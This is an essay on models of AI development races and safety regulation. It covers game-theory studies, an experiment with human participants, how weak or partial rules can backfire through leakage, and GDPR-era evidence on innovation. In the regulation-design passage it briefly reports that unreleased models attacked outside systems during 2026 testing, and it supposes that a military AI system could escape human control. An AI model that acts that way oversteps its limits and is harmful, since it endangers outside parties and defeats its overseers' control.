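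Part of that conclusion depends on a questionable assumption. The model includes developers that start out safe and then copy their competitor's previous move. If the competitor is unsafe, these developers ignore precautions from the second round onwards, but the payoff table assigns them no risk of disaster. Without detection, this lets their strategy spread at any risk above 25%, well below the 50% at which safety benefits both developers. If they ran the same risk as other developers who ignore precautions, that threshold would rise to 50% and the excess caution would disappear, though it remains possible when detection is common.

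It is unclear which kind of race frontier developers are in. They earn billions from current products, as in a long race, but many of their executives and investors expect much larger rewards for whoever first builds far more capable systems.

### Penalties and rewards

A rule needs some way to make developers follow it. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) extends the short race by letting safe developers punish unsafe ones or reward each other. A safe developer might punish an unsafe one by reporting its misconduct or refusing to share research with it. This slows the unsafe developer, but it takes effort, so it slows the punisher too.

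In the range where developers wrongly neglect safety, strong punishment works even if it is inefficient. If it brings both sides to a complete halt, the careless developer no longer gains from its speed, and safe behaviour spreads wherever it benefits everyone.

Punishment causes trouble when it slows the unsafe developer much more than the safe one who imposes it. If it reduces the unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the safe developer's from 1 to 0.7, the safe developer becomes the faster of the two and wins the prize. Safe behaviour can therefore take over even when the risk of disaster is only 10% and everyone would be better off moving fast. The paper calls this over-regulation.

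Rewards avoid this problem in the model. If a safe developer helps another safe one work faster, safe work becomes more competitive, but nobody slows unsafe developers when the risk is low. If the help adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the helper's, the helping strategy beats unsafe behaviour at any risk above 44%, compared with 78% for safe developers that don't help each other. Helpers remain rare because other safe developers accept the help and give none. In the range where developers neglect safety, punishment usually improves it more than rewards do, except when rewards are large and highly efficient.

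Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products. This advice is less useful to people who fear that AI is advancing too fast, because the rewards would make safe developers advance even faster.

### Voluntary pledges with penalties

A regulator that cannot measure the risk might also let developers choose whether to accept a rule. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, examined agreements in which two developers promise to work safely, which take effect only if both accept. A developer that breaks its promise faces a penalty, either from the other developer or from an outside institution, but one that refuses to promise can ignore precautions without penalty.

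Refusing to pledge gives a careless developer no advantage, because developers willing to pledge also ignore precautions when their competitor refuses. The two then move at the same speed and earn the same amount. Their earnings differ only when each competes with its own kind. Two willing developers earn B/2W each, and two unwilling ones earn (1 − p_r) × sB/2W each. Those same two payoffs determine whether safety is better for everyone, so pledges spread if it is and fail otherwise.

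In the simulations, this arrangement largely avoided over-regulation when risk was low and reduced unsafe behaviour when it was moderate. Penalties still mattered, because some developers broke their promise when penalties were inefficient.

This result gives only limited support to the White House accord, which has no penalties and whose signatories did not say they would abandon precautions if a competitor did. The model also lets a developer opt out on the assumption that its disaster would hurt only itself. Few governments would accept that reason for exempting a company from rules on biological weapons.

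### Developers with unequal influence

The models so far treat all developers as equally connected, but some companies compete in many markets and influence many others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates races in networks where each developer competes with its neighbours and copies the successful ones.

Arranging the developers on a regular grid, where everyone had the same number of neighbours, changed almost nothing. But when a few developers had many more connections than the rest, unsafe behaviour became less common in short races, and the range of risks that needed a rule narrowed. The best-connected developers tended to act safely, and others copied them.

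In other runs of the simulations, some of these central developers always worked safely. When the risk was moderate, a few of them were enough to draw much of the population towards safety. When it was low, most of the others kept working fast, so little innovation was lost. This supports focusing rules on the most influential companies, at least where smaller ones are likely to follow their example.

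There are reasons to be cautious about this. Developers in the simulations add up their earnings from all their races, so well-connected ones can earn a lot and attract imitators. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, the results looked much like those for equal networks. The simulated networks also contained up to about a thousand developers, whereas only a few companies train frontier models. A company that is behind may also try to overtake the leader by doing the opposite of what the leader does, rather than imitating it.

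### How the number of teams and their knowledge affect risk

In an earlier model, information is more of a concern. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

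Two other quantities determine how tempting it is to skimp on safety. The first, μ, is the highest capability a team can have. If μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and skimping on safety brings little advantage. The second is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy with another team's success as with its own, and at 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

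If μ is 2 and enmity is 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams or when they know more about the competitors' capabilities. A team that knows nothing about them can only guess whether cutting corners would change the result. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team knows how close the second one is and chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3, and so a 70% chance of disaster.

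Both patterns have exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because just the weaker teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, for example, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Making everyone's capabilities public can also be safer than keeping them private if enmity is low and skill matters little.

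This result gives critics of transparency laws only limited support, because the teams in the model learn about each other's capabilities, whereas laws such as California's SB 53 mostly require companies to disclose how they manage risks. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Reducing enmity is the more reliable remedy in the model because it always lowers the risk. With μ at 2 and five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

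The model also supports a common safety standard. In both cases where teams know their own capability, the most capable team wins even if others cut corners on safety. A rule that made every team fully safe would prevent the disaster without changing the winner. Such a rule would do no harm however low the risk, because finishing earlier has no value in the model. This is the main reason the model supports regulation more than the model of Han and colleagues does.

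*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a more recent economic model in which splitting an industry among more companies can also be dangerous. Companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and fragmentation shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) has a negative expected value for them. Mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments can then improve welfare, but only in some circumstances. Giving each company more resources always speeds up development, but whether it also raises the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

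### An experiment on falling behind

Models assume that people respond to incentives in a particular way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports a test with real people, recruited online. Each participant played a technology company racing against one other person. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices made after the first round by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

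In each round, participants chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The winner received a bonus worth £2, but could lose all earnings from the race in a setback. The risk of a setback grew with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

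Participants responded less to risk than the theory predicts. They chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured in an earlier task, did not predict their choices either. According to the researchers' model, participants facing the 90% risk should have started safe and then copied their competitor. This prediction failed, which is a reason to distrust exact bounds such as 33% and 78%.

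The competitor's behaviour mattered more. Someone who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time would choose it between 65% and 70% of the time, depending on the statistical model, if the competitor had just chosen it.

The evidence about falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. When both participants had chosen safe development in the previous round, being one full step behind raised the same person's rate of unsafe choices from 50% to about 57%. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another.

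Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns don't prove cause and effect. Still, the finding about copying is strong enough to take seriously. If unsafe behaviour provokes more of it, a rule that stops one company from cutting corners may also change what its competitors do. But company executives have far more at stake than £2, and they have lawyers, safety staff and reputations to consider.

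### If a disaster harms everyone

People who want AI regulation mostly fear disasters that would hurt others besides the company responsible. In one extension of *To regulate or not*, Han and colleagues assumed that a careless developer's disaster also took away some or all of a safe competitor's earnings. This changed neither bound in the short race, because the safe developer had already lost the prize and had almost nothing left for the disaster to destroy.

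But that extension leaves the payoff of two unsafe developers unchanged. Suppose that either one's disaster would wipe out the earnings of both, and that the two risks are independent. Each developer then keeps its earnings only if both avoid disaster, which has a probability of (1 − p_r)². Two unsafe developers earn (1 − p_r)² × sB/2W each, so safety is better for both when

p_r > 1 − 1/√s.

With s at 1.5, this lowers the bound from 33% to 18%. If there are five developers and a disaster at any one of them hurts them all, the square root becomes a fifth root and the bound falls to about 8%. Developers would still do too little about the risk. In the two-developer race, safe behaviour spreads without a rule only when the risk is above about 71%, so a rule helps over a wider range of risks.

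The public may lose even more. Return to disasters that cost each developer only its own earnings, but suppose that each also costs outsiders h times as much as the developer would have earned. The combined payoff from an unsafe developer is now sB/2W × (1 − p_r − h × p_r), compared with B/2W from a safe one. Safety is better for society when

p_r > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h).

If outsiders lose as much as the developer would have earned, h is 1 and the bound is 17%. If they lose nine times as much, the bound is about 3%. At a risk of 10%, a rule that lowers welfare in the original model would then raise it. Developers still ignore precautions up to a risk of 78%, because the outsiders' losses don't affect their own earnings. Tan's *The Suicide Region* also counts failure as more than the loss of a developer's investment. It tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up AI investment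 despite acknowledging that doing so could end in catastrophe.

An opponent of regulation could fairly reply that outsiders benefit from AI too. If they gain g times as much as the developer when things go well, the bound becomes (1 − 1/s) × (1 + g)/(1 + g + h). With both g and h at 9, it rises from 3% to about 18%. Large public benefits make speed more valuable, but if disasters harm outsiders at all, a rule still does harm over a smaller range of risks than in the original model.

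### How much speed is worth

How much harm a rule can do also depends on how the model treats time. The model averages payoffs over the rounds of a race, so finishing in two-thirds of the time makes the prize worth 50% more per round. That assumption might be reasonable for a company that can start another equally profitable race as soon as it wins one, but it is less plausible for a technology that people will develop only once.

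Suppose safe development takes three years and unsafe development takes two, so s is again 1.5. If a year's delay reduces the prize's value by 5%, two safe developers share 95% of its full value, while two unsafe ones share all of it if they avoid disaster. Safety is better for both at any risk above 5%, even if a disaster would harm nobody else. Anyone who thinks each year of delay would lead to many deaths, or that a hostile country might win the prize in the meantime, would assume a loss larger than 5% and therefore get a higher bound.

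Most real rules also fall between doing nothing and removing all risk. If every developer obeys the rule and its direct cost is small, the value of an outcome in the original model is its speed multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. With no rule, a speed of 1.5 and a 30% risk would give a value of 1.05. A rule that removed the risk entirely but reduced speed to 1 would make the outcome worse, at 1.00. A lighter rule that reduced speed to 1.3 and halved the risk to 15% would give about 1.11, which is better than either no rule or the strict one. A paperwork requirement that reduced speed to 1.3 but left the risk at 30% would give only 0.91. A lighter rule can therefore be worthwhile even when a strict one would slow development too much, but a high risk does not justify a rule that fails to reduce it.

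## How weak or partial rules can lower safety

Most race models assume that a safety rule covers every developer and that they all obey it. Actual rules often set a low standard or cover only some companies. Such a rule can leave people less safe than no rule, because the companies it doesn't cover also react to it.

### A developer and a specialist

Many AI products pass through at least two companies. A general-purpose developer such as OpenAI trains a model, and a specialist adapts it for one market, for example as software that summarises doctors' notes. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a game in which the two companies respond to a safety rule. It runs in this order:

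1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer's model, for the specialist's finished product, or for both.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer decides how much safety to build into its model.
4. The specialist decides how much to add.
5. They sell the product and divide the revenue. If either has pulled out, neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, customers pay more for safer products, and revenue equals the final safety level. A company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Adding 0.25 costs about 0.06, while adding 0.5 costs 0.25.

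Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. Without a rule, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Neither adds more, because it would pay the whole cost of any extra safety and keep only half of the extra revenue.

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49 and asks nothing of the developer. The product was already safer than that, but now the specialist can't sell anything below 0.49, and the developer knows it. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist has to supply all 0.49 itself. That costs the specialist 0.240, and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it still earns slightly more than it would by pulling out. The developer earns 0.245 without spending anything, up from 0.188, and the product is less safe than before.

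The developer could not have done this without the rule. If the developer had added nothing, the specialist would still have added only 0.25, and the developer's half of the revenue would have been 0.125.

With an equal split, the game's formulas give these results:

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
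| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the product only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.0 for the product only | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer's model, 1.0 for the product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by almost a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, dropping to it would lose the developer more revenue than it saved on safety work, so the developer keeps safety at 0.50. A minimum of 0.50 or more cannot lower safety, because the product must be at least as safe as it was without the rule.

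Renegotiating the revenue split does not solve the problem. In the paper's calculation, companies that know about the 0.49 minimum choose the split that maximises their combined profit. The developer gets about 88% of the revenue, each company adds 0.245 to safety, and final safety is again 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum backfires.

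### When a rule helps both companies

The rule in the last row of the table makes the product twice as safe and raises both companies' earnings by a third. The companies could not have reached this result by promising each other to do more, because the specialist moves last. Once the developer had added 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than by keeping its promise. The developer would expect this and do less from the start. A legal minimum for both companies removes the option of doing less, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device".

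Their general condition is that the regulator raises the developer's minimum slightly above what the developer would have done anyway, and raises the product's minimum by twice as much. Each company must then do the same amount of extra work. In the example, both companies earn more until the minimums reach 0.75 and 1.5. Stricter rules would make the product safer still, but at the companies' expense.

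A strict minimum for the product alone also achieves a safety level of 1.0, but the developer takes all of the profit, so any additional expense would drive the specialist out of the market. A developer in this position would rather have the government regulate only its customers than regulate both it and them. That is a reason to look closely when a large AI company argues for rules on uses of AI instead of on models. But a company that asks for rules on both may simply want assurance that its partners will do their part.

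### How far the result applies

The paper appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. Yildirim (2026) reported on it under the headline *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, which is much broader than the finding. In the paper's game, a rule backfires only if the required safety level is below what the companies would have reached anyway and the rule falls mainly on the specialist. Laufer himself wrote in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the game does not measure any existing law.

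The finding doesn't count against California's SB 53, which regulates developers of frontier models. The EU currently has nearly the opposite of the dangerous arrangement, because its duties for makers of general-purpose models already apply while its rules for high-risk uses don't start until December 2027.

The game also describes ordinary product defects better than it does catastrophes. A hospital will pay more for software that makes fewer mistakes, but it has little reason to pay more for a model that is useless to terrorists. If companies would do no work on some kind of safety without a rule, they have nothing to cut back, so even a weak minimum cannot make matters worse.

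The game's other assumptions could lead it to understate or overstate the real problem. It assumes the specialist can make up for any safety work the developer skips, but Laufer points out that a medical software company cannot easily find weaknesses it inherited from the underlying model. A product that only the specialist has made safe may therefore be more dangerous than its score suggests. Competition could help, because a developer that kept up its safety work would save specialists money and might win their business. The proofs cover one developer and one specialist, and Laufer and colleagues leave competition for later research.

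A weak rule might also make a stronger one less likely, because legislators think they have already dealt with the problem. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* calls this "regulation fatigue". Weak rules might instead get people used to the idea of regulating AI, and the post finds the evidence for both effects unclear. It also points out that supporting SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act did not crowd out a stronger bill, because neither was competing with one. A weak federal law could still do harm by overriding stronger state laws.

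### When a rule covers only some developers

A rule can also fail because it doesn't cover some developers. Leakage happens when a rule causes AI work to move from regulated companies or places to unregulated ones. The following numbers are only an illustration.

Suppose companies within a regulator's reach do 80% of frontier AI work, at a risk of 1.0 per unit of work, and less careful companies elsewhere do the other 20%, at a risk of 2.0. Total risk is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 1.2. A new rule cuts the regulated companies' risk to 0.6 per unit. If no work moves, total risk falls to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.88.

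Each percentage point of work that moves adds 0.014 to total risk, because its risk is 2.0 instead of 0.6. If 10 points move, total risk is 1.02, which is still lower than without the rule. The rule starts to increase total risk once about 23 points have moved, which is 29% of the regulated companies' original work.

That break-even share is equal to the cut in risk divided by the gap between unregulated and regulated risk, or 0.4/1.4. It is the same whether the regulated companies start with 80% of the work or 50%. It depends heavily on how careless the other companies are:

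| Risk per unit outside the rule | Share of regulated work that must move before the rule backfires |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 67% |
| 2.0 | 29% |
| 5.0 | 9% |

So leakage can make a rule backfire only if the unregulated companies are more dangerous than the regulated ones were before the rule. It takes less leakage to make a weak rule backfire. If the rule cut regulated risk only to 0.9, it would start to do harm once 9% of the work had moved. But a weak rule costs less to obey, so it probably drives away less work.

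### What carbon rules show about leakage

Climate policy offers a comparison, because a carbon price can push factories to countries without one. Economists usually measure leakage by dividing the increase in emissions elsewhere by the cut at home. *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) found that simulations mostly predicted leakage of 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. In the AI example, 14% leakage would mean that about 2 points of work moved and total risk fell to 0.91.

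Studies of carbon rules after their adoption have found modest leakage or none. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had caused any. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, estimated that for countries with binding targets under the Kyoto climate treaty, emissions from making the goods they imported from countries without targets were about 8% higher.

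These results suggest that people tend to overestimate how readily an industry will move, but they are weak evidence about AI. Carbon prices were low for years, and the EU gave many factories free permits to keep them from leaving. A steel company also has to build a new mill to move, whereas an AI company may be able to rent computing power abroad. But frontier developers depend on enormous data centres and a few skilled people, and neither is easy to relocate.

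Customers can switch to a competitor faster than a developer can relocate. In June 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East, the US government required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. A few weeks later, Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, released Kimi K3, and it then let anyone download the model's weights. Customers may therefore find an alternative within weeks, although the timing doesn't show how many switched or whether Moonshot acted because of the restriction.

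### Arguments that regulation could raise the risk of extinction

Some people who worry that AI could cause human extinction think regulation could increase that risk. The online post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes this case in four short stories. Its author uses them to illustrate patterns and does not expect all of them to come true.

One story describes an extreme case of leakage, in which the United States shuts down its leading labs after a frightening film about AI. Some researchers leave for India and Australia, while work continues in China. Within one to four years, AI is as advanced as it was before the shutdown, but the countries developing it care less about safety. The safety research that Americans did on small systems in the meantime turns out to be useless.

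For this to happen, most of the work would have to move to more dangerous places, and the extra years would have to produce almost nothing of value. The first condition depends partly on how far ahead American companies are. Leakage can also happen without any law. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that when safety measures are optional, cautious labs adopt them and slow down while reckless labs pull ahead. A rule covering both cautious and reckless domestic labs would prevent this among them, even if it did nothing about foreign labs.

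Work can also move out of public view within the same company. A developer that needs approval to release a model but not to use it internally may keep its most dangerous model for internal use. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, would therefore require companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project.

In another story, a law directs safety work to the wrong problem. An employee named Alice worries that a new model has dangerous abilities that the standard tests have missed. Her manager orders her to work on the model's trouble recognising people with facial tattoos instead, because the law requires this before he can launch it. Legislators wrote the law before a technical advance made it obsolete.

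The testing incidents of 2026 partly support this argument. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the models that attacked outside systems had not yet been released to the public. A rule that covered only released products would not have applied to them. MacCarthy and Beier conclude that governments should also regulate development and testing, though a sceptic could say that regulators will always lag behind developers.

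Kokotajlo's proposal is less likely to become obsolete because it does not prescribe a method. He would have each developer publish the goals and limits its AI is supposed to have and its reasons for believing the AI has them. Outsiders could at least see if the reasons were poor. Alice could then write about the abilities that worried her, although her manager might still prefer something more reassuring.

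### Whether governments can be trusted with these rules

The other two stories are about who gains power. In one, a regulator approves large computing projects for defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, but turns down a small team that wants to study how AI models work. This happens because the regulator's forms suit organisations with long-standing government ties, not because the regulator is malicious. In the other, a licensing law drives out open-weight models, and three companies end up producing most of the country's manufactured goods. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) similarly warns that rules on developing models, as opposed to using them, could create a power imbalance severe enough to destroy society.

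Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, doubts that governments have good enough incentives to reduce the danger. In a discussion of the post, he argued that companies are better than governments at taking the future into account. A farmer about to retire has a reason not to exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, while a politician near the end of a final term has nothing comparable to sell.

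This argument works for damage that reduces a company's value, but shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. If a company is worth $500 billion, a disaster that costs the public $5 trillion hurts its owners no more than one that costs $500 billion. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways but questions whether governments can improve them.

Kokotajlo replied that supporters of regulation already know that it "often sucks or misfires". They want to try anyway because they expect a world without regulation to be more dangerous. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to this kind of reasoning. He thought the rules that the most worried people want might cause a catastrophe, by leading to totalitarianism or by putting governments in charge of making AI safe when companies would do it better. If those people are wrong about the danger, drastic measures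 could ruin a situation that would otherwise turn out well.

Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. The strength of that argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is without regulation. Suppose a rule halves the chance of an AI catastrophe but adds 5 percentage points of risk of a political one. Someone who puts the original danger at 80% would expect the rule to reduce the total to about 45%, but someone who puts it at 10% would expect no improvement, because the rule would remove 5 points of risk and add 5.

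Kokotajlo shares many of the critics' worries about capture. He does not support AI regulation in general, and said that tests and safeguards of the kind then under discussion could lead to a "selective pause" that spared the largest companies. This was partly why he left OpenAI. He would be happy with a complete pause, partly because a simple rule is harder for companies to bend than a complicated one, but thought the companies were too powerful for it to happen. His most ambitious proposal was a single United Nations project in which many countries could vote on each major training run. That would eliminate leakage if every country joined, but it would also concentrate power in the way Ngo fears.

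### Military exemptions

Governments often exempt their own most sensitive uses of AI. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Armies have reason to want such exemptions, since publishing a weapon's weaknesses would help the enemy. But military ownership does not make an AI system less dangerous if it escapes human control, and secrecy means fewer people can notice a mistake.

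A government with no AI laws could run the same military programme as one whose laws exempt military work. A commenter on Tabarrok's post therefore thought that people who worry about governments mishandling AI should want rules that restrict governments. A rule with an exemption is worse than no rule only if it moves work to less careful developers, for instance if a company cancels a civilian project and takes a military contract to avoid the rule. In the earlier example, moving 5 points of work to a military programme with a risk of 2.0 would raise the total risk from 0.88 to 0.95, still well below the original 1.2.

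Exemptions also affect what companies can refuse. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Such a contract allows more uses when fewer laws apply to the military.

### Designing rules to avoid these failures

Legislators can prevent the backfiring in the developer-and-specialist game by regulating the developer as well. The developer's minimum need not be high. A law requiring the 0.25 that the developer already provides would stop it from cutting back and keep the product's safety at 0.50, despite the weak rule on the specialist. A symbolic minimum would not be enough. With minimums of 0.05 for the developer and 0.45 for the product, final safety would still fall to 0.45. So writing a large company's existing practices into law can be useful even if the company asked for it.

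The EU AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that this duty depends on how officials interpret a single definition.

A government can limit leakage by regulating everyone who sells in its market instead of everyone who develops AI on its territory. The EU AI Act does this, so an American or Chinese company that wants European customers cannot escape it by training a model elsewhere. In the example, suppose half the work outside the rule came from companies that wanted access to the regulated market and cut their risk to 0.6 to get it. Total risk would fall to 0.74 instead of 0.88.

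Climate policy has a similar tool, a charge on the carbon in imported goods. Branger and Quirion found that this charge reduced average predicted leakage from 14% to 6%. But conditions on market access don't constrain a foreign company that doesn't want to sell in that market, and they do little to constrain the use of an open-weight model that anyone can download. They can cover work before release only if the regulator asks how a company developed and tested its model before allowing the model to be sold.

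Legislators can exempt military systems from publication requirements and still require testing. Evaluators with security clearance could run the same tests on a military model as on a civilian one and report the results privately to a legislative committee. Legislators can also keep the exemption narrow, as the EU did with the word "exclusively", so that a company cannot exempt a model it sells to the public by also selling it to the army. Neither measure would affect another country's military programme, which only an international agreement could cover.

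## How much regulation slows AI development

The lost-lead argument depends on the premise that regulation slows the developers it covers. A rule might slow research, so that a company reaches a new capability later. It might instead delay the release of a finished model, push companies or investors to another country, or keep new companies from starting.

Of these effects, only slower research directly shortens a lead in a race, though lost sales and investment can eventually slow research by leaving less money for it. If a privacy regulator keeps a finished American model out of Germany for two months, German customers have to wait, but the developer can keep training its next model. If a rule stops the developer's own researchers from using the new model for two months, they lose a tool and the next model may come later.

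Most AI rules are too new for economists to have measured their effects. The best studies cover older privacy and employment laws, and their findings apply more to small companies than to frontier developers.

### Apps and start-ups after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how companies use personal data. Since May 2018, regulators have been able to fine violators up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

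*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. Many of the missing apps would have been popular. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total, because developers can't easily tell in advance which apps will succeed. The researchers estimated that consumers would eventually get about a third less benefit from apps.

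The study lacks a good comparison group because the GDPR covers anyone who handles EU residents' data, wherever the company is, and so it reached apps all over the world. Google was also removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store in 2018. Janßen and colleagues judged that the timing of Google's policy changes did not fit the drop, but the number of apps in Apple's store barely changed when the law took effect, which suggests that Google caused at least some of the drop.

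Their survey of 650 German app developers gives smaller numbers. One in seven had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These figures could be too low, since the survey missed developers who had gone out of business.

The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman counted venture capital deals from January 2014 to April 2019. They found that after the GDPR, monthly deals for EU companies fell 26.1% relative to those for American companies, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The drop was about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. It was larger in the first six months than in the next six.

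A relative drop can overstate the loss to Europe if some of the money moved to America. Suppose each side had 100 deals a month and ten moved from Europe to America. Europe would then have 18% fewer deals than America, 90 against 110, although it had lost only 10% of its own. But Jia, Jin and Wagman found a similar drop when they compared the EU with countries other than the United States, so this probably does not explain most of their result.

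Later work suggests that the law also affected who organises the investment. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors became less likely to lead deals in EU companies or to finance them alone. Lead investors evaluate a company and bring in other investors, so Europe may have lost some expertise along with the money.

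The GDPR studies are good evidence that a broad law can keep small companies out of a market, but much weaker evidence of how regulation affects frontier developers. A single lawyer's bill may lead a hobbyist to abandon an app that earns €2,000 a year, but it would not lead OpenAI to abandon a model. The results apply best to start-ups that adapt AI for banks or hospitals. The AI Act's high-risk rules will cover many of these start-ups.

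### French companies with 49 employees

French labour law places much heavier demands on companies once they have 50 employees, such as setting up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* to measure how regulation affects innovation. A company with 49 employees has less reason to invent something, because success might force it to hire another person and become subject to the stricter rules.

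The share of companies that innovate does fall sharply just below the threshold. Since those companies might be unusual in other ways, the economists also looked at what happened when demand grew in a company's export markets. Companies usually innovate more when this happens, but those just below the threshold increased their innovation much less. The rules had about the same effect as a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

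The rules discouraged minor improvements but did not reduce patents for radical inventions, perhaps because a company that is going to cross the threshold wants a success big enough to justify complying with the rules.

If AI rules slowed a frontier developer by the same 5.7%, a year's progress would take about three weeks longer. But the French mechanism hardly applies at the frontier, because few ambitious AI companies would stay below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold to avoid its heaviest duties. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025. At that rate, a company with $200 million in revenue would have $940 million a year later. Giving up that growth to avoid publishing a safety framework would make little sense. Radical inventions also probably matter more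 in a race than minor improvements, although much AI progress comes from many small improvements added together.

### Programmers in Italy without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because of privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to the concerns. The sudden announcement let economists compare programmers who had just lost access to ChatGPT with similar programmers who still had it.

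*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. The study used data on more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

That figure comes from a paper that its authors have since replaced with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). The newer paper uses data on more than 36,000 people to compare programmers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, though they got slightly less done on routine tasks such as debugging. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely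 to record any work on the first two business days of the ban, and the quality of their work rose. One possible reason is that they had been wasting time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

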